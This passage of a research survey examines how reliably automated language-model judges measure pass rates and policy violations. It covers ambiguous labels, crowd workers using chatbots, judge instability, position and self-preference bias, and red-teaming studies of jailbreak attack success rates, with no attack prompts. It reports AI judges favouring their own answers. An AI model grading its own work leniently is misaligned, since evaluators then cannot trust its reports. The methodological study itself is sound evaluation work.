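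Ambiguous cases can shift a rate considerably. Suppose that 10% of responses clearly violate a policy, 80% clearly don't, and the remaining 10% could reasonably go either way. Human raters who split the ambiguous cases evenly would produce a violation rate of 15%. A judge that always flags those cases would produce 20%, and one that always clears them would produce 10%. Compared with the human rate, each judge appears to be biased by 5 points, even though all of its labels are reasonable.

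Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how many raters saw two defensible answers unless the instructions say what to do in that situation. Without such instructions, infinitely many underlying patterns would produce the same labels. They recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. In the example, this would give 10% yes, 10% maybe and 80% no, and the benchmark could report a violation rate of between 10% and 20%. The instruction matters because people also choose an undefined "unsure" when they are merely confused. Where a "maybe" option is impractical, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, called a response set.

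They tested how much this matters for choosing a judge, using eight commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked like the best judge and Mistral Small ranked seventh when they compared forced choices. When they compared response sets instead, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions about which outputs to suppress were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

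The human response sets in this experiment were partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values for how often a person who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes", based on the range they had measured in the judges. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how badly the usual procedure can go wrong than of how often it does. Checking a particular benchmark need not take much annotation, since about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings from people were enough to choose judges almost as well as a full set of response sets.

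### Annotators who ask a language model

A crowd worker can paste a labelling task into a chatbot and submit its answer. If several workers do this, their errors are no longer independent, and a majority vote is much less useful. The labels may also agree with an automated judge because a similar model produced both, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Early estimates of how often crowd workers use AI models to do their work were alarming, but many came from writing tasks that are tempting to hand to a model. For instance, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) asked 168 crowd workers on Prolific to summarize scientific abstracts, which the researchers chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. Researchers also had to infer AI use from writing style, keystrokes or what workers admitted.

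The newest measurement, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed ChatGPT use directly by matching the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their donated chat histories. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over the period.

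The 1% figure may be too low, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. It may be too high, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. It is also a judge-only rate, since a language model decided which submissions counted as assisted. The model's kappa with human labels was 0.76 on 100 submissions, and false alarms can inflate the estimated rate of a rare event even at that level of agreement. However, the model could only flag submissions that coincided with a ChatGPT conversation, which limits the number of false alarms.

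If 1% of labels come from a chatbot, they can move a violation rate based on single labels by at most 1 percentage point, even if all of them are wrong. This hardly matters for a rate of 20% but could matter a great deal for a rate of 0.1%. Chatbot use is also uneven across workers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small annotation team could easily have none of these workers or happen to depend on one.

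The platform matters even more. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of the Prolific participants and more than 80% of those on Mechanical Turk. These figures count people suspected of using AI for at least one written answer, so they aren't comparable with the 1% of submissions. Fully automated respondents are a separate problem, also mostly on Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and detected automation in 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer of those on the other platforms. Most of the automated respondents looked more like scripted bots than language models.

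Current safeguards against annotators using AI suit written answers better than labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written responses. The most common clues were an AI-like style, which a yes-or-no label can't show, and unusually fast completion. Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, but more than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions visibly forbade AI.

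Asking people not to use AI may still be worthwhile. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 participants on Prolific, they detected no AI use, although the baseline was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. A few workers account for most of the problem, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across studies as well as checking individual responses.

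### Asking the same people again

New models need to be scored as they come out, but by then a benchmark's original annotators may no longer be available. Arnal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, because as they lose access to the experts, adding new models becomes impractical without repeating the whole study. A different group of experts would also produce different numbers.

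The difference in harshness between two groups of experts could easily be larger than the gap between two models. Most of the EuroExec experts gave average scores between 3.5 and 4.0. The two best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 4.14 and 3.91, only 0.23 apart. If a harsher group of experts graded next year's model, it could appear to have fallen behind only because the graders had changed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by mixing some of the old responses into the new group's work without marking them as old. Comparing the two groups' scores for those responses then shows whether the new graders are harsher, and by how much.

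Repeating a study also requires knowing who the annotators were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, checks whether each paper reports how the researchers recruited, screened and trained annotators, and what expertise and language proficiency the annotators had. Without these details, a later team can't tell whether a changed result comes from the model or the annotators. Rerunning an automated judge is far easier, but *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that a judge can be highly repeatable and still biased.

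### Is human judgement the target or one more instrument?

Arnal and colleagues take human judgement as the standard. In their view, open-ended professional work has no single perfect answer, but practitioners can recognize when an answer meets their profession's standard. On this view, disagreement between experts is information about the task, and an automated judge is good to the extent that it reproduces what experts think, including their differences. Lee and colleagues define a pass rate in terms of human judgement, which fits this view.

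The opposing view is that human labels are measurements that can be wrong. The strongest argument for it is that evaluators already act as if it were true. They discard careless raters, take majority votes and call in experts to overrule crowds, none of which would make sense if every human label were correct by definition. On this view, an automated judge could be more accurate than the annotators checking it, like the perfect judge in the invented example.

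Agreement figures can't easily settle this question, as a result from EuroExec shows. Arnal and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the answers. Its rankings matched those of individual experts with a τ of 0.47 to 0.51, while the experts matched one another at only 0.34 to 0.43. Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact, because the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Its average scores ranged from 4.54 down to 2.72, while the experts' ranged from 4.14 to 3.04. Someone who sees labels as noisy readings would say instead that the judge is less noisy than a single expert.

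That explanation seems incomplete, because stretching the scores doesn't change their order, and τ depends only on order. The judge could also score well by ranking the models by general quality, in much the same order on every question, while overlooking specific flaws that an expert would notice. Both explanations predict the same correlations. Telling them apart would require examining individual answers on which the judge and the experts disagree and working out who had the better reasons.

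The two views conflict less once a benchmark's designers define its target as what qualified people would decide after reading carefully, with a rubric they understand. Human judgement then defines the right answer, but any particular label can still be wrong, so when a judge and an annotator disagree, the annotator may be the one who is mistaken. In the invented example, the perfect judge and the single annotator disagree on 335 of 10,000 responses. An expert who reread just those, without knowing which label came from which source, could correct all of the annotator's mistakes. On contested responses, however, the expert's label is one more opinion, and the designers have to state whose judgement the benchmark's rate describes.

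## How consistent are judges, and how well do they grade tasks?

An automated judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Evaluators often offer consistency as evidence that a judge works, because rerunning it is quick and cheap. A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same response again under the same settings. It is stable if its verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded prompt, a different grading scale or a newer version of the judge's underlying model. It is valid if its verdict is right. A program that passed every response would be perfectly repeatable and stable, but it would report a pass rate of 100% for every model.

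### Running the same judge again

Language models pick each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for that pair. The median across pairs was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on 28% of the pairs more than a fifth of the runs were in the minority. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, so verdicts should vary less in ordinary grading.

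Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the figure to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the rest to small variations in how the provider's computers run the model. However, the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have looked unstable. One pair still split evenly at temperature 0, as would be expected if the judge always picked the first answer.

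*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rules out this explanation by keeping the input identical. Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times. It gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the prompts. On the other 20%, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model still came out ahead overall in all ten runs because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

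For the same reason, rerunning a judge makes a pass rate only slightly more precise. Suppose a pass–fail judge is about as unstable as that Gemini judge, so that on 20% of responses it gives its usual verdict only four times in five. If half of all responses get a pass, the variance of a single verdict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Inconsistency between runs contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 of this, or 13%. Even an unlimited number of reruns would therefore reduce the standard error of the pass rate by only about 7%, the same reduction as running the judge once on 15% more responses.

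### What a vote can fix

Reruns are more useful when the verdict on a particular response matters, for instance when a developer wants to know which tasks a new model fails. Yagubyan calculated how many runs it takes for a majority vote to match the majority of all 50 runs. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%. These are averages, and the 15 least stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach even 90%. Because the benchmark is the judge's own long-run verdict and not a human label, using 11 runs makes verdicts more repeatable but may not make them more valid.

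An invented example shows the limits of taking a majority vote over repeated runs of a judge. Of 1,000 responses, the judge always grades 100 incorrectly, grades another 200 correctly 80% of the time, and always grades the other 700 correctly. A single run makes 140 errors on average. A majority vote of 11 runs makes about 102, and adding more runs cannot bring the total below 100. If the 100 persistent errors are all false passes, they raise the estimated pass rate by 10 percentage points, however many runs are used.

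Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the judge grades a particular response correctly only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 verdicts is correct about 25% of the time, because voting makes the judge's most common verdict, which is wrong in this case, even more likely.

Persistent errors seem to be common. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs of answers. It was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. By a standard formula, k votes with a correlation of ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 11 votes are worth about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7 and barely more than one at 0.95. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

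Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, report a much larger benefit from repetition. Their judges scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct only if the best answer had the highest score outright. Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, but it also reduced ties, which counted as errors, from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Ties fell by more than accuracy rose, so breaking them could account for the whole gain. Pass–fail verdicts have no such ties, so repetition is unlikely to improve them this much.

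Their cheapest technique looks more useful for pass rates. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for that type of question, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid, raised accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. Most of the gain came from maths questions, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety questions, where it rose by 3.3. With eight runs, the sentence still added about 2 points, while an example answer with its score added nothing. Smaller models gained the most from repeated runs. With eight runs and the extra sentence, the mini version of GPT-5.4 matched eight runs of the full model at about a quarter of the cost.

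### Changing the prompt, the scale or the model

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the original and tried both on ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges, given the same prompt, agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs (kappa 0.51). These numbers are rough because the pairs were few and all close, but they suggest that changing the prompt or the model can affect verdicts more than rerunning the judge does.

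The grading scale has a smaller effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two scores always match and falls when scores are noisy or one side is consistently harsher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

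These differences are small compared with those between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing but only 0.517 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench, where the 0–10 scale did slightly better. The results are a good reason to use the same scale for every model, but only weak support for using 0–5 on every task. Li and colleagues also warn that easy benchmarks can make a figure pooled over several benchmarks look excellent.

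A newer model isn't reliably a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, up to M2.7, on four sets of human-labelled judgements and found no reliable gain from any one release to the next. Among the Qwen3 models, the only clear gain was from the smallest to the next smallest. No judge was best on all four sets. Changing the judge can also change the reported rate, even if the new judge is equally accurate.

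Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update hosted models silently, so a judge model can change without the evaluator's knowledge. An evaluator can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of responses and rerunning the judge on it from time to time.

### Agreement with preferences and with correct answers

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. They used three benchmarks made of pairs of answers. MT-Bench records which chatbot answer people preferred. JudgeBench labels pairs by objective correctness, in areas such as maths and coding. RewardBench pairs an answer its creators chose with one they rejected. Here are the results for six of the judges. Position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%, in percentage points.

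| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 | 4.5 |
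| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 19.2 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa removes, but that can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three labels (either answer wins, or they tie), and if they were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties. If kappa includes them, as seems likely, the judges handled ties badly, and the agreement rate doesn't show this.

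The choice of benchmark hid differences between judges even more than the choice of measure did. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o score almost the same on either measure. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 is right 81% of the time and the other two about 67%, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth place to twentieth. JudgeBench is closer than MT-Bench to what estimating a pass rate requires.

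The best judges on JudgeBench were right about 96% of the time, a high score for hard questions. Norman and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even, so these models might do better with it on.

### The order of the answers

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. When Norman and colleagues showed Qwen 3 8B every pair in both orders, it picked the same position about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. A strong preference for one position makes a judge more repeatable because that position stays the same from run to run.

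The bias tends to be worse on hard questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 17% of JudgeBench ones, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench. On the adversarial pairs that Yang and colleagues used, swapping changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and still changed 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's.

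Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. A judge that grades one response at a time avoids order bias.

### Length and style

Early research found that judges preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this on MT-Bench. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The researchers used only one prompt and one measure, and they caution against concluding that the bias has gone. A correlation over ordinary answers is also an imprecise test, because longer answers may differ from shorter ones in quality too.

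Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by padding answers with the same harmless text. Their bias measure, which is zero when padding has no effect, fell from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges are evidently harder to influence this way, but a bias of 0.13 on deliberately difficult pairs suggests length can still change the verdict in close cases.

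### Answers from the judge's own family

The evidence that judges favour their own answers is strong for rankings and more mixed for pass–fail verdicts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so writing good answers does not in itself make a model look biased. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

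The preference persisted when the judges had no rubric, and it weakened slightly when they were told which model wrote each answer. Simple bias toward a brand is therefore an unlikely cause. It is more likely that each model wrote its answer with the factual claims and style that it also rates highly as a judge. In simulated consultations with patients, Ansari and colleagues found a smaller preference of 0.53 to 0.62 places.

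A judge that ranks answers has to put some below its own, but a pass–fail judge can pass them all. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied pass–fail verdicts on criteria that a program can check, so the right verdict was known. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failed responses by the rate at which it passed failed responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

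On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and were clearly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges. On the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench, most ratios were above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio probably reflects how rarely it passed other models' faulty code.

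Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations from OpenAI. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high. These figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five language models rather than physicians. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own responses more harshly than other models' responses. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and it was also stronger on criteria that deduct points. On IFEval, using a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

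Studies differ on whether judges favour answers from models in their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable preference after adjusting for human scores of the same answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards related models, but not enough to change the models' ranking. When a benchmark compares models from several companies, it is still safer to use a judge from none of those companies, or a committee of judges, than to use one of the models being compared as the only judge.

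### Wrong answers that the judge can't recognize

GPT-5's result on LiveCodeBench may reflect its ability more than favouritism. When GPT-5 writes faulty code, it has usually missed the fault, and it may well miss it again as a judge. The same problem arises when a judge shares another model's misconceptions. Dorner and colleagues' reversed ranking, described earlier, is the extreme case.

Even in a less extreme case, a judge's specificity depends on which tasks a model fails. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of wrong answers on tasks it could solve and 40% on tasks it couldn't. A weak model passes half of its tasks, and the judge could solve 80% of those it fails. The judge's specificity for this model is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%. A stronger model passes 80% of its tasks, and the judge could solve only 20% of those it fails. The judge's specificity for the stronger model is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8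 × 0.4 = 51%.

The stronger model has far fewer wrong answers, yet false passes add about 10 points to its pass rate, compared with 8 for the weak one. An evaluator who assumed a specificity of 84% for both would expect only about a third of the stronger model's actual number of false passes.

### One rubric against more elaborate methods

The RAND study by Dev and colleagues, the source of the earlier cost estimates, tested how closely five OpenAI and Anthropic models, acting as judges, could reproduce experts' scores. It used four sets of responses that experts had already graded: 235 argumentative essays by school students, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialized biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences from a supplier. The study measured the average distance between the judge's and experts' scores as a percentage of the scale's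 range.

The simplest method gave the judge the instructions, the rubric and the response in one prompt. The other methods split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, graded each checklist item separately, had a language model rewrite the rubric, or used software called DSPy to search for a better prompt. The table gives the average error of GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt, of an older or weaker baseline model, and of nonexpert people.

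| Responses | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Baseline judge | Nonexperts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 34.6% | not tested |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | not tested | 18.7% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 12.9% | not tested |

The study's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is how much error fell when a better model and the simple prompt replaced the baseline judge. The baselines were weak, either an evaluation model built on Llama 2-class technology or the small GPT-4.1 nano, so much of the improvement comes from the newer models.

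The more elaborate methods rarely helped and sometimes made grading much less accurate. On harmful requests, the rewritten rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%, and the automatic prompt search raised it to 46.9%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted to the artificial examples used for tuning. Checklist grading reduced the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on biology questions from 26.3% to 15.5%, but did not reduce GPT-4.1's. Similarly, Lail and Markham found that one extra sentence helped more than most of their complicated additions.

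Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the nonexperts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 therefore did at least about as well as the nonexperts, but three people per task are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

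An average error of 13.4% on the essays is about two-thirds of a point on their scale of 1 to 6. If a pass needed a 4, errors of that size could change the result for any essay near that score. Their effect on the pass rate would depend on whether the judges tended to score too high or too low, which this measure doesn't show. The biology test may overstate the judges' accuracy, because all the answers came from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023 whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a current model's.

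### Grading against a reference answer

A judge with the correct answer in its prompt only has to decide whether the response says the same thing, and fairly modest models can do this well. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models and three experts compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and mark each one wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa was 0.801 between pairs of experts and 0.813 between the best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, and the experts. Of the 54 judges, 27 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. A model's size and age mattered little, since Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did slightly better than GPT-4.1.

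Han and colleagues required good kappas as well as high correlations because a judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even when the judge is consistently harsher. In their illustration, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge could rank models well and still give a pass rate that is far too low.

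*Beyond Case Law* (2026) is a benchmark of legal questions that each have an official answer. Its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but it passed 62.1% of them, while the raters passed 72.0%. Measured against the human ratings, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%, so its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity was 97%. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

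A reference answer can help a judge catch wrong answers, but a judge that follows its wording too closely may reject right ones. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the judge and the medical experts all had the reference answer, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.649. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while language-model judges relied more on whether an answer's wording matched the reference and often missed errors that the reference didn't cover. Evaluators could reduce wrongful rejections by listing acceptable variants or stating which details are essential.

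Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, reports that its judge matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers, while two experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because only the first measures agreement with the consensus. A third expert settled the two experts' 84 disagreements among 925 answers, each time overruling one of them. On average, the two experts therefore matched the consensus on about 95.5% of answers, and the judge departed from it more than twice as often as they did. This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because their own votes helped form the consensus.

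The standard is also easier to meet where experts disagree a lot. For the exam answers in *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts had an average kappa of only 0.49, and a group of judges was closer to the average of two experts than the third expert was. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives better evidence that a judge can replace one expert, because its experts agreed much more, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.91, and the judges' kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 fell within the experts' range on each question.

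### Grading item by item

An itemised rubric replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points, and its standard judge is GPT-4.1. OpenAI checked this judge against about 61,000 physician grades for 34 general criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's original test. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of the same data and got 0.707, so this judge's agreement with physicians has been very stable.

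Its validity is harder to assess because the physicians often disagreed. In *MeditronFO* (2026), they scored 0.672 against one another on this data, while another judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.698 against them. But on a subset of 52 conversations in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, the physicians scored 0.728 and the automated judges 0.667 to 0.674. For the Japanese version itself, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. So the judges are roughly comparable to a single physician, but one physician's opinion does not predict another's very reliably on this task.

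Switching judges changes HealthBench scores in a way that a simple adjustment can't correct. *MeditronFO* found Gemma 4 31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones, so the gap between the two judges' scores depends on the mix of criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compared models only under the same judge and did not compare their scores with published HealthBench results.

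Random errors on individual criteria partly cancel in a points total, but they accumulate when a pass requires meeting every criterion. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and the judge recognizes a met criterion 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it passes only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the responses that meet all ten, which is its sensitivity for the whole task. If it also catches 90% of unmet criteria, it passes about 8% of the responses that miss exactly one. A true pass rate of 60% would then be measured as 48% or less, provided every failing response misses at least one criterion that the judge catches this reliably.

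## How well do judges measure policy violations?

Unlike the correctness of a maths answer, whether a response violates a policy depends on the policy, and people often disagree about where a violation begins. A harmless response can also sound harmful, as when a model uses the word "bomb" while refusing to explain how to build one. Because violations are often rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a few percent of harmless responses can make the estimated violation rate several times too high.

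Most of the evidence on safety judges comes from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its policy. They call a prompt that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak, and usually call the resulting violation rate the attack success rate.

### Where a violation begins

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge, whose training data or prompt then determined what counted as a violation.

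To find out how much this matters, Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators from those papers to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The first author labelled every response and found 48 violations (4.6%). The table shows results for four of the evaluators. The first counts any response that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a violation, and the other three are trained classifiers.

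| Evaluator | Violations missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation was easily the worst of the four at telling violations from harmless responses. It missed 73% of the violations, and only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. Yet its reported rate was the closest to 4.6% because its false alarms roughly offset its misses, so comparing only the overall rates would have made it look like the best evaluator.

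OpenAI Moderation's errors had two main causes. The first was a difference in policy. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. The second was that it flagged refusals, which no sensible policy would count as violations. Of the 34 Llama 3 responses it wrongly flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

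Differences like these can change which model looks safer. The human labels gave violation rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Larger differences depended less on the choice of evaluator. All eight evaluators found that a second, much stronger attack succeeded far more often than the first, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

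The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 39 of the 48 violations were among the other 112. High agreement between safety judges can therefore come almost entirely from obvious refusals, even when the judges disagree about most of the violations.

The evaluator closest to the human labels (kappa 0.81) was GPT-4o, prompted with criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no. With a different prompt, GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as violations gave a violation rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

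The human labels also depend on how the policy defines a violation. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted any response that supplied steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, they required that the response could plausibly cause harm, so they didn't count an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, though two of the classifiers flagged it for violence. Applying the rule also took knowledge that a single annotator may not have. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

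### Four judges and one set of responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. All four judged the same 596 responses, and the reference label for each response was the majority label of three human annotators.

Gao reports each judge's precision and sensitivity, and from these one can work out the violation rate each judge would report. The judge's correct flags make up a share of all responses equal to the true rate × sensitivity, and dividing by precision gives the share it flags in total:

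judge-only rate = true rate × sensitivity ÷ precision.

Gao's counts of correct flags imply that about 270 of the 596 responses, or 45%, were harmful. The last column follows from the formula.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Judge-only rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

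A paper that used the first judge would report that more than half of the attacks succeeded, and one that used the last would report that almost none did. Precision alone would not reveal the problem, because Qwen2.5-3B was right in about 16 of the 18 cases it flagged but missed about 254 other successful attacks.

Gao describes the classifier as flagging too much and the prompted judges as flagging too little. This description fits the two Qwen models but not Phi-3.5-mini, which was worse than the classifier on both measures.

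The results are weak evidence against prompted judges in general. All three prompted judges were small models from 2024, Gao did not tune the prompt, and the responses came from a set meant to validate the HarmBench classifier. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the best evaluator was a prompted model, and the HarmBench classifier caught only 56% of violations instead of 97%. Its sensitivity evidently depends heavily on the responses and on who defines harm.

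### Two unsafe shortcuts

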